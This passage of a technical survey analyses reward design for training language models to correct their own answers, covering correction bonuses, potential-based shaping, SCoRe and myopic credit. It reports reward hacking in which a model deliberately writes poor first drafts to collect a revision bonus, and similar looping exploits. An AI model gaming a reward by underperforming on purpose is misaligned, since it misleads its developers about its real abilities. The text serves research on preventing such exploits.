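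If the gate also required a right first answer, the model couldn't exploit the bonus, but it could never earn it either, because it would have nothing to correct. Designers therefore have to reward the first answer separately, outside the gate. Cheng and colleagues use both kinds of protection. Their verifier checks correctness first and penalises programs that call ready-made library functions instead of doing the work, and they use PrimeEcho separately to address hacking across turns.

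### When a safe reward doesn't teach correction

The payoff test has a drawback, which Cho and colleagues' reward illustrates. Suppose a model gets a question wrong twice and earns 0. It can improve by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it, which earns c, or by learning to fix its mistake on the second attempt, which earns 1. The reward favours correction over copying only if c is below 1. But then a model that could get the first answer right would earn more by planting a mistake and fixing it, so no choice of amounts can both favour correction and pass the test.

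At c = 1, where the two strategies earn the same, Cho and colleagues found that the two answers became tightly linked and the model didn't learn to correct itself. The DeepMind group also saw this behaviour collapse when they used a bonus within the safe limit. At c = 2, where being right first earns twice as much as fixing a mistake, training became unstable. Cho and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because the total reward didn't show which answer had earned it. Neither result proves that safe rewards can't work, because the models were small, and a larger model that already revises its answers sensibly might not need the reward to favour correction.

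Final accuracy rose in Han and colleagues' experiments under a reward that penalized every revision, which is somewhat encouraging. Their models had already practised answering, judging and revising on prepared examples, and had separate training in judging their answers, so they may have needed less reward for revising. But the gain could have come from better first answers, so it is weak evidence that the models kept learning to correct themselves.

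With Abbasloo and Cheng's reward at the limit, the models mainly learned to keep their answers when challenged. When eleven leading models challenged them, they gave up right answers less often than models with ordinary training, by 25.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B. The double reward for correcting a mistake without help seems to have helped little, because recovery when the model and the challenger were both wrong barely rose for Qwen and fell for Gemma.

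A designer can accept some risk and choose a reward between the two limits. For Qwen2.5-1.5B after Cho and colleagues' training, honest errors stay unprofitable as long as c is above 0.24, which corresponds to a bonus of about 7. To make errors that the model can always fix unprofitable too, c must be about 1, which corresponds to a bonus of 1. Between those values, the reward favours correction but is safe only if the model doesn't discover errors that are easy to fix. The range also narrows as the model learns to fix more of its errors. If the same model learned to fix 60% of its honest errors, c would have to be above 0.64, and the largest safe bonus for those errors would fall from about 7 to about 2.

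## Bonuses that cancel out over the whole trajectory

A model that gets more than two turns can collect a correction bonus more than once. Suppose it answers the same question six times, alternating between wrong and right, and earns a flat bonus b for each fix. It collects 3b in bonuses, while a model that is right all six times collects none. If every right answer also earns 1 point, alternating earns 3 + 3b and staying right earns 6, so alternating earns more once b exceeds 1. If only the last answer earns a point, alternating earns 1 + 3b and staying right earns 1, so alternating earns more with any positive bonus. A model that decides when to stop could add turns to collect more bonuses. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of a task.

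A designer can remove the incentive to repeatedly break and fix an answer by making the penalty for breaking it equal to the bonus for fixing it. Suppose every turn after the first adds a bonus of α times the change in score, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that starts wrong and alternates for six turns gets α − α + α − α + α = α. It would get the same total by fixing its answer once and leaving it alone. But a model that starts wrong and ends right still gets α more in bonuses than one that is right throughout. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, removes this advantage by applying the same rule to the first attempt.

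### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known case of a repeated exploit in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. They report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on reward shaping). The agent earned a reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

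Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short row of positions, where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward step, a forward step earns 2 points. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and with no time limit and no discounting, the bicycle can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every backward step, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as before either change.

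Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the failure in a controlled experiment. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. In 20 runs, the agents earned a bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None learned the task, and they moved in loops in almost every test. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2 points in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earned at most 1 point. With the same distances but a matching penalty for moving away, agents ended training with a success rate of 97% on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

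### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer attaches a number Φ, the potential, to every state the agent can be in. For a language model, a state is the question plus everything written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

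They prove that this extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the trajectory.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory, each discounted in the usual way. For example, a three-step trajectory passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and s3 and has one extra reward for each step.

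| Step | Weighted extra reward |
|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) |
| s1 to s2 | γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1) |
| s2 to s3 | γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2) |

The potentials of s1 and s2 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total is γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0), or γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0) for a trajectory of T steps. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s0), which depends only on the question. The average return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the full ranking of policies stays the same.

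Because the bonuses cancel out within each trajectory, the result holds even if the model can't see the whole state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only the squares around them. The guarantee would also apply when designers delete a language model's earlier reasoning between turns, as Baronio and colleagues do.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that each step withdraws the potential that the previous step added. Any potential left after the last step stays in the return because no later step withdraws it.

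A flat correction bonus cancels out over the whole trajectory only if the final potential is set to zero. Suppose the bonus is b per fix, let γ be 1, and let Φ be b times the number of fixes the model has made so far. Each fix raises the potential by b, so the bonus has exactly the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every turn. But after six turns that alternate between making an error and fixing it, the potential is 3b, and the model keeps a total bonus of 3b. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the last step subtracts 3b and the total bonus is zero.

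Müller and Kudenko apply the same rule to trajectories that training cuts off at a fixed length. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps, where a discount factor of 0.99 had reduced its weight to about 0.04. Leaving it in place would be much less safe for language models, which usually get only a few turns. After two turns, a leftover potential still has a weight of 0.16 with a discount factor of 0.4, and it counts in full with a discount factor of 1.

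*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless the designer can assume something about the task, any change other than rescaling the original reward or adding a bonus that cancels out may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves the stronger result that no other added reward is safe even across a much smaller range of environments.

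In a given task, bonuses that don't cancel out can also be harmless. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such bonuses exist in any non-trivial environment. A correction bonus below the safe limit of 1/γ is a simple example. It doesn't cancel out, but two right answers still earn more than a corrected mistake.

### Two attempts and the missing payment

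In the two-attempt format, let the potential be 0 for the bare question, c × r1 after the first attempt and 0 at the end. A right first answer then earns an extra γc immediately, and the second attempt carries a charge of c, which counts as γc towards the first attempt. The return of the first attempt is

r1 + γc × r1 + γ(r2 − c × r1) = r1 + γr2,

the same as without the extra reward.

The DeepMind bonus of α(r2 − r1), applied to the second attempt alone, consists of a reward α × r2 and a charge α × r1. The charge is the withdrawal in the cancelling scheme, with c = α, but the model never received the payment it is meant to withdraw. This is why, when the first attempt's return includes the bonus, a right first answer costs the model γα. A designer can restore the missing payment by adding γα × r1 to the first attempt's reward. The return becomes

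r1 + γ(1 + α)r2,

and the charge for being right first is gone.

The table compares the totals at γ = 1 and α = 10. The last column uses the fully cancelling scheme, with any value of c.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Bonus on second attempt only | With the missing payment | Fully cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| right | wrong | −9 | 1 | 1 |
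| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the missing bonus is added, a right first answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever happens next and however large α is. A model therefore gains nothing from making a mistake on purpose, even one it is certain to fix. The scheme also works over more turns. If the bonus at every later turn is α times the change in score, then at γ = 1 the bonuses over the whole trajectory add up to α times the last score. Six answers that alternate between wrong and right, ending with a right one, earn the same total bonus as six right answers.

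However, the repaired bonus makes the final answer count eleven times as much as the first and no longer rewards correction as such. The model can collect it by being right from the start and copying its answer. This return is close to the one Kumar and colleagues used when they tried to reward only the second answer, which ended in behaviour collapse.

### Why a cancelling bonus can't make correction preferable

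A cancelling bonus is safe because it can't change how trajectories compare, but this also limits what it can do. If only the final answer earns a point, a corrected mistake and two right answers both earn 1. If both answers earn points, the corrected mistake earns 1 point less. Adding a potential changes neither comparison, whatever the value of c. Müller and Kudenko make a similar point about tasks with a goal, where the original reward has to provide the incentive to reach the goal because shaping can't create it.

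A cancelling bonus can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, the bonus produces the same updates as starting with different estimates. A good potential works like a hint about which states are promising. When two strategies tie, the hint could in principle determine which one the model adopts, because the model may settle on the one it learns first.

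How well this approach works depends on the learning algorithm. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its initial value estimates were 0, but hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested cancelling rewards on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. But learning was much less sensitive to the size of cancelling rewards than to the size of ordinary ones, which would be useful in correction training, where the size of the bonus matters so much.

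With GRPO and whole-trajectory credit, a cancelling bonus has no effect on learning, not even on its speed. All samples in a group start from the same question, so the bonus shifts each total by the same −Φ(s0), and GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group's average.

Crediting each attempt with its own and later rewards lets the bonus affect individual updates. In the earlier group of four samples, with 1 point for each right answer and c = 1, the second attempts would score 0, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The margin for keeping a right answer would fall from +0.5 to −0.25, and the margin for fixing a wrong one would rise from +0.5 to +0.75. This encouragement to fix errors averages out over many groups, because the deduction applies to every second answer that follows a right first one, whether the model keeps or breaks it. Dividing by the standard deviation can upset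 this balance, because each group then gets a different scale.

Forbes and colleagues describe two methods that let a bonus influence training and then remove its influence on the final policy. One gives bonuses during the trajectory and subtracts their total at the last step. In the two-attempt format, the subtraction would cancel the bonus immediately, because the only correction happens on the last step. The other, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, reduces the bonus linearly to zero before training ends.

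A correction bonus that fades during training seems more promising, though it would need to be added to a reward that is safe on its own. If the first and final answers both still earn points once the bonus is gone, a planted mistake loses a point, so further training discourages it. If only the final answer earns points, the habit might remain, as noted earlier.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent can explore for a long time without scoring. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus that offers no guarantee. Their own method did improve on the ordinary bonus, using learned estimates of future reward to adjust the bonus only where it would change which action is best. Applied to correction, this would mean lowering the bonus whenever it exceeds the break-even value. The protection would depend on how well the training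 estimates k and f, which change as the model learns.

### What can go wrong during training

The theorem compares complete returns and does not cover the path that training takes towards the best policy. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, stepping into lava ends the attempt with no reward. The potential was zero when an attempt ended and negative everywhere else, rising towards zero near the goal. Stepping into lava therefore raised the potential to zero at once. Halfway to the goal, they measured an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward.

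Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so dying is never the better choice. But agents died more often early in training. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, for agents that could see a 7-by-7 or a 5-by-5 area.

| Bonus | 7-by-7 view | 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
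| Shortest path around the lava | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The choice of potential also affected what the agents eventually learned. With the larger view, final success on the lava task was 93% with the shortest-path potential, 76% with no bonus and 61% with straight-line distance. On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 without a bonus did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was a small side effect of discounting that rewarded standing still. When they shifted the potentials to reverse this effect, 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. These are small navigation tasks, and there seem to be no comparable results for correction training, but they do show that a bonus that is harmless in theory can still keep a model from learning a task.

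The guarantee also requires the training to count the later charge in full. Suppose the designer's formula uses a weight h for the payment, while the training gives the second attempt's reward a weight of γ. The first attempt's return is then

[1 + (h − γ)c] × r1 + γr2.

The potential cancels only if h equals γ. With h = 0.4, γ = 1 and c = 2, a right first answer directly loses 0.2 points, and the model gains by planting a mistake if it is as good at fixing the mistake as at keeping a right answer. The DeepMind bonus under whole-trajectory credit corresponds to h = 0, where the offsetting reward is missing.

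Cutting credit between the attempts means setting γ to 0. The first attempt is then credited with its bonus but not with the later deduction, so a right first answer gets a reward of 1 + hc. This error doesn't encourage planted mistakes, because the potential rewards being right, but it would be harmful with a potential that rewards something else. If Φ rose with the length of the first draft, the model would get the bonus for a long draft, and the deduction would count only towards the second attempt, which can't shorten the first draft. The model would learn to write longer drafts, just as it would with an ordinary bonus for length.

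Other parts of modern training also weaken the guarantee. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes that designers need to check how several features affect the guarantee, including stored samples from earlier policies, learned value estimates and reward normalisation.

### Progress rewards for reasoning steps

A designer may also want to reward each step of a long chain of thought for the progress it makes, because a single reward at the end gives the model little information about which steps helped. A natural measure of progress is the change in v, the chance that the model will finish with a right answer. The designer can estimate v by letting the model complete its solution several times from a given point and counting how often it succeeds. Klassen's slides recommend potentials that approximate the value of each state, which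 supports using something like v as a potential.

In the following example, the model makes two attempts, and each attempt is one step. The chance of a correct final answer is 0.50 at the start, 0.95 after a correct first attempt and 0.10 after a wrong one. After the second attempt, it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

| Attempts | Progress on the first | Progress on the second | Total |
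|---|---|---|---|
| right, then right | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| wrong, then right | −0.40 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| right, then wrong | +0.45 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| wrong, then wrong | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The progress rewards always add up to the final score minus 0.50. They don't cancel completely, because the potential at the end is the final score instead of zero, but the remainder only adds to the reward for a right final answer. This gives the model no reason to start wrong, since the large gain from the fix only makes up for the earlier loss.

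Either of two small changes to the formula would bring the exploit back. If the designer rewards gains and ignores losses, as in the bicycle example, a corrected mistake earns 0.90 and two right answers earn 0.50. If the designer starts counting after the first attempt, the corrected mistake earns 0.90 and the two right answers earn 0.05. The sum still cancels from turn to turn, but the model's first attempt now sets the starting point.

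Crediting each attempt only with its own progress avoids both problems here, because a wrong first attempt immediately loses 0.40. It protects much less against planted mistakes, which the model can easily fix, because v is based on eventual success and barely falls after such a mistake. Suppose v starts at 0.95 and stays there after a right first attempt, but falls to 0.90 after a planted mistake. The model then loses only 0.05 points for the mistake, and any other reward for correcting it could easily outweigh that loss.

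Estimates of v also change as the model learns, but the bonuses can still cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* derives a version of potential-based shaping with potentials that vary over time, and Müller and Kudenko note that changing potentials still preserve the best policies. The designer has to subtract the same number that the previous step added, so the simplest approach is to estimate v once at each point and use that estimate for both the addition and the subtraction.

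Several published rewards for improvement in language models don't meet these conditions. Tang and colleagues' flat bonus for better chart code, like the bicycle's reward, doesn't penalize a decline. ReflexiCoder's reward for the gain from the first program to the last does penalize a decline, but it starts counting at the first program. ReflexiCoder also has a separate reward for changes between versions. No potential can make that reward cancel, because several small gains earn a different amount from one large gain of the same total size.

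ReflexiCoder rewards the gain in score from the first program to the last. Adding the first program's score to that gain at full weight would leave only the last program's score, so the reward would favour neither a flawed first draft nor a correction.

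## Keeping the bonus away from the first attempt

A correction bonus teaches a model to make mistakes on purpose only if training credits the first attempt with the bonus that the second attempt earned. Designers can therefore keep the bonus large if they credit it only to the second attempt, as the DeepMind group did in 2024. Others have given every sample in a group the same first attempt, or trained the model on mistakes collected earlier.

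### The two stages of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues call their method SCoRe, for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. In stage one, the model earns a reward only for its second attempt and pays a penalty if its first attempts drift from those of the original model:

r2 − β × (KL divergence of the first attempt).

The weight β is 10 to 25 times that of the ordinary KL penalty. This stage teaches the model to give second answers that differ from its first ones, while the first ones stay roughly as they were. Without this stage, behaviour collapse starts early, and later training has few corrections to learn from.

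Stage two drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts. The first earns r1, and the second earns r2 + 10 × (r2 − r1). The update for each attempt uses only that attempt's reward, so the first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens on the second.

This detail is easy to miss because the main formula for stage two adds the two rewards together. A developer who credited both attempts with that sum would bring back the incentive to start wrong. Kumar and colleagues rule this out in an appendix to the 2024 version, stating that all their experiments used "only the instantaneous reward", which is equivalent to γ = 0. The 2025 conference version adds a diagram showing which reward trains which attempt.

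In SCoRe, only the credit rule prevents planted mistakes. The strong KL penalty applies in stage one, where there is no bonus. Only the ordinary penalty remains in stage two, and it is far too small to deter planted mistakes, as calculated earlier.

Kumar and colleagues may not have chosen the rule for this purpose. They present both stages as a defence against behaviour collapse and never mention deliberate errors on the first attempt. Cho and colleagues write that SCoRe introduced the KL penalty to stop the model from degrading its first answer, but Kumar and colleagues don't give that reason. Their only reported test with γ above 0 used a bonus below the safe limit, so it couldn't have revealed the exploit.

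### What the bonus does under separate credit

When each attempt gets its own reward, the bonus works differently from how its formula suggests. The table gives the second attempt's reward at α = 10. (The figures here and in the next three paragraphs are arithmetic on the published rule.)

| First attempt | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | −10 | 11 |
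| wrong | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In both rows, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one. The first answer can no longer change when the model writes its second, so subtracting 10 × r1 lowers the reward for every possible second answer by the same amount. On average, the bonus therefore pushes the model in the same direction as a plain reward of 11 points for a right second answer. It makes the second attempt count for more relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, but it doesn't favour correcting a wrong answer over keeping a right one.

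The subtraction can still make training less noisy, because SCoRe compares samples that have different first answers. At the rates at which the trained Gemini 1.5 Flash kept right answers and fixed wrong ones, a plain reward of 11 for a right second answer would average about 10.7 points after a right first answer and 1.6 after a wrong one. Differences in reward between samples would then depend mostly on the first answer. With the subtraction, the averages are about 0.7 and 1.6, so the differences mostly reflect the second attempt.

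A developer who doesn't trust the separation could give a plain 11 points for a correct second attempt and reduce the noise another way. If some of that reward then counted towards the first attempt by accident, the first attempt's return would be r1 + 11γ × r2. This doesn't favour a mistake as long as the model keeps right answers at least as reliably as it fixes wrong ones. With the published bonus, the same accident would create a strong incentive to get the first attempt wrong.

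### SCoRe's results

SCoRe raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 60.0% for first answers and from 41.4% to 64.4% for second answers. Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| No stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
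| Imitation of successful corrections in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| No fresh first attempts | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the separation works, because first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without a bonus of 10. Each row seems to come from a single training run, and a test of 500 questions could miss a small effect. But if the model had learned to plant mistakes in many of its first answers, first-answer accuracy in the first row would be clearly lower.

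For code, the group trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Accuracy on second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while accuracy on first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, so all of the improvement came from the second attempt. The fall is two problems out of 164, which could easily be chance, and the credit rule gave the model no incentive to fail the first attempt.

For the same computing time, reviewing answers also raised accuracy more than sampling extra ones. Taking the most common answer from 32 separate attempts at each maths problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the 32 into 16 first attempts and 16 reviews of them raised it by 10.5. When the group let the model continue to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

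Choosing which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep happens outside the update, but it could bring the incentive back. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, it was 11 × r2 − 9 × r1, which falls when first answers improve and second answers don't. A checkpoint with 60.0% accuracy on first answers and 64.4% on second answers would score 1.68, and one with 55.0% and 64.4% would score 2.13, so the group would have kept the worse one. Selection can only choose among versions that training has already produced, so it encourages weak first answers much less than training on the bonus does. Choosing checkpoints by second-answer accuracy, with a minimum for first-answer accuracy, would avoid the problem.

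### When the first-attempt penalty fails

Stage one works badly on some small models. Training collapsed when Cho and colleagues applied its KL penalty to Qwen2.5-1.5B. They attributed the collapse to the model's tendency to repeat its first answer almost word for word.

They tested this explanation by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen to give different answers on its two attempts. Its training examples paired first answers from Qwen with second answers from Gemini. This copy trained without collapsing, even with the penalty at 0.25, the weight that SCoRe used for code. The original Qwen also did not collapse when they removed the penalty.

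Llama-3.2-1B fits the explanation less well. It made no edits in 99% of the cases where its second answer was wrong, and with the penalty its reward quickly fell to zero, as expected. But it eventually collapsed without the penalty too. Cho and colleagues suspect this was caused by the pass-or-fail reward, which gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from.

Small size alone doesn't cause the failure. Kumar and colleagues ran SCoRe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and stage one raised the accuracy of second answers on MATH from 16.8% to 20.0%, while the accuracy of first answers changed little, from 16.8% to 17.6%. A developer can check for the problem in advance by measuring how often the model changes its answer.

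### One first attempt for the whole group

Tang and colleagues train a model to reproduce charts in code, and they separate the attempts by changing how they draw samples. For each chart, the model writes one first draft, the code runs, and the model then writes eight different revisions of that draft. The researchers compare the revisions with each other and update the model only on the revisions, treating the first draft as part of the question.

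Because all eight revisions start from the same draft, this removes the noise that SCoRe's subtraction only reduces. It also makes the bonus redundant when scores are right-or-wrong. The bonus multiplies each revision's score by 1 + α and subtracts α × r1. The subtraction changes every reward in the group equally, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication, so a bonus of any size leaves the update unchanged. Tang and colleagues list no bonus for this kind of training.

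They compared it with training on both drafts, where the reward is the final score plus w times the first score, plus a flat bonus b if the revision scores higher. The table gives results on ChartMimic, a chart-reproduction test scored out of 100.

| Training | First drafts that ran | First score | Final score | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drafts, w = 0, b = 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
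| Both drafts, w = 0, b = 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| Both drafts, w = 0.5, b = 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |
| Shared first draft | 91.7% | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8% |
| Shared, then both drafts, w = 0, b = 0 | 94.3% | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |
| Shared, then both drafts, w = 0.5, b = 0.1 | 96.5% | 83.7 | 83.5 | 81.1% |

The second row shows a measured case of planted mistakes, which is much stronger evidence than Abbasloo and Cheng's remark or Cho and colleagues' learning curves. Adding a bonus of only 0.1 lowered the first score by 15 points and left the final score almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues write that the model exploited the reward by "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". With the bonus, the revision improved on the draft in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.4% without it. Anyone who looked only at the gain between drafts, which rose from 2.1 to 17.6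 points, would have concluded that the model had become excellent at correcting itself.

The result also matches the earlier arithmetic for graded scores at w = 0. Many of the spoiled drafts crashed, but the model also weakened drafts that ran, since revision raised the score by an average of 10.1 points where both versions produced a chart. The first score, 66.7, is higher than the share of drafts that ran, which is impossible if a crashed program scores zero. Either crashed programs receive some credit or one of the figures is wrong, but the drop is too large for this to change the conclusion.

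Sharing the first draft taught the model to revise. Where both methods were run, revision raised the score by 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.21 for ordinary training on both drafts. The gain is small, and revision improved 14.4% of cases but made 8.4% worse. First drafts were also slightly worse than under ordinary training, as expected when nothing rewards them.

Tang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that trains both drafts on the final score alone. This combination had the highest final score in the comparison and kept most of the ability to revise. Neither stage included a bonus. When they added the bonus to the second stage and gave the first draft a weight of one half, the model repeated its code in 81.1% of cases.

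They also tried using half of the samples for ordinary single-draft training and half for revising a shared draft. The model then repeated its first draft 63.0% of the time and barely improved it. So separating the attempts removes the reward for planting mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns to correct its errors.

The published model, which also learned from a second model's ratings of the charts, scored 83.5 on its first draft and 84.8 on its second. A version trained only on single drafts scored 84.3. On this measure, training the model to correct itself raised the final score by 0.5 points but lowered the first-draft score by 0.8.

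### Masking wrong answers

Another way to protect the first attempt is to mask it, leaving its words out of the training loss. Han and colleagues mask wrong first answers so that the model learns to judge and revise an error without learning to write it. Masking can work well for imitation, as it did in Ye and colleagues' light fine-tuning, because imitation training can only make the text included in the loss more likely.

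In reinforcement learning, masking only the wrong first answers would leave part of the exploit in place, because training also makes low-scoring text less likely. In the earlier group of four samples with whole-trajectory credit, the one right first answer had a margin of −1.25. Masking the three wrong first answers would stop training from making the corrected mistake more likely, but training would still make the right answer less likely, which shifts probability to other answers.

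If the model's first-answer accuracy is p, right first answers account for 1 − p of the average push towards mistakes. At an accuracy of 60%, masking only the wrong first answers would therefore remove 60% of the push and leave 40%. To remove it all, the designer has to mask every first answer or credit first answers only with their own score. Han and colleagues' last stage trains on both answers, so its protection comes from the penalty on every revision, not from masking.

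### Practising on stored mistakes

A designer can also collect wrong answers beforehand and train the model only to correct them. The model doesn't write the first attempt during this training, so the reward can't teach it to write a worse one. *ScRPO* (2025), for example, has the model practise on errors collected earlier.

The drawback is the mismatch described earlier between stored errors and the ones the model now makes. Kumar and colleagues also measured it with MBPP-R, a test in which a model repairs wrong programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right programs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But the gain didn't carry over to the model's own programs. When the fine-tuned model reviewed those on HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

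SCoRe's results table includes a run without fresh first attempts, which is probably a similar case. Kumar and colleagues don't describe this run in detail, but it presumably used stored first answers. The gain from review fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. However, they report that adding stored answers to fresh ones helps substantially when training data is limited.

Cho and colleagues' version with fixed first answers had mixed results for the same reason. On MBPP, review raised accuracy by 19.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.2 for Qwen, but lowered it by 0.2 for Llama. With the version trained on fresh first answers, the gains were 12.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder, 9.2 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama.

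Regularly refreshing the stock of errors would keep it closer to the model's current mistakes. If the model could influence which errors enter the stock, refreshing it would also slightly weaken the separation between the bonus and the first attempt. But no reward would teach the model to do so as long as the training update excludes those first answers.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) narrows the reward further. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce the failed first attempt, even though the model can earn a reward only after failing.

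Like SCoRe, this method has to keep the reward for a correction from crediting the first attempt. If training credited the whole trajectory, a right first answer would earn nothing and a corrected mistake would earn the full reward. That would give the model an even stronger incentive to start wrong than a bonus on top of ordinary rewards. The method also needs a verifier to decide when the model has failed, so it doesn't by itself teach the model to notice errors without help. Because nothing rewards a right first answer, the designer has to train first-attempt accuracy separately.

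### Myopic training and path-specific objectives

These methods all use myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a situation that will increase its reward later. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes this as a general defence against multi-step reward hacking. SCoRe applies the same idea to two attempts by setting γ = 0.

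Myopic training also removes the incentive for useful preparation. A first draft that fails one test but has a clear structure may be easier to finish than a messy draft that fails none, but with γ = 0 the model gets no reward for the clear structure. Baronio and colleagues rejected myopic credit for this reason.

*MONA* deals with this by having an overseer, either a person or another model, judge how useful each step is likely to be and add that judgement to the step's immediate reward. In correction training, a judge could give extra points for a readable draft or for marking an uncertain step. The judge has to score the draft before seeing the second attempt, because if it rewarded drafts for leading to large corrections, the bonus would reach the first attempt after all. A judge that overrates drafts with obvious, easily fixed flaws would cause a milder form of the same problem.

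*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a finer tool. An action can affect the total reward in several ways, or along several paths, and the designer trains the agent only on the effects along acceptable ones. A first answer affects the total in three ways:

- it earns its own score, r1
- it changes the chance that the second answer is right
- it sets the starting point for the correction bonus, which lowers the bonus by α if the first answer is right.

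Only the bonus makes a mistake attractive. Setting γ = 0 removes it from the first attempt's credit, but also removes the second attempt's score, which rewards a first attempt for preparing a good second one. A designer could instead credit the first attempt with r1 + γ × r2, leaving out the bonus, and credit the second attempt with its score and the full bonus. A right first answer would then return 1 + γk on average, and a wrong one γf. Since γ and f are both at most 1, a wrong first answer can never return more than a right one, however large the bonus is.

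With graded scores, a first draft that scores δ lower would increase the total reward only if it raised the second score by more than δ/γ, which is a reasonable requirement for real preparation. This combination is an inference from the formulas. Counting the second score towards the first attempt could also strengthen the incentive to copy again, as in Kumar and colleagues' test with γ = 0.8, which ended in behaviour collapse.

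### Both attempts share the same weights

Giving each attempt separate credit controls which words each reward trains, but the same network writes both attempts, so training one can still change the other. This explains why first answers improved even when Kumar and colleagues trained only the second attempt. In Tang and colleagues' work, the first-attempt score also rose, from 75.2 before reinforcement learning to 79.8 after training on shared drafts, although the update never included a first draft.

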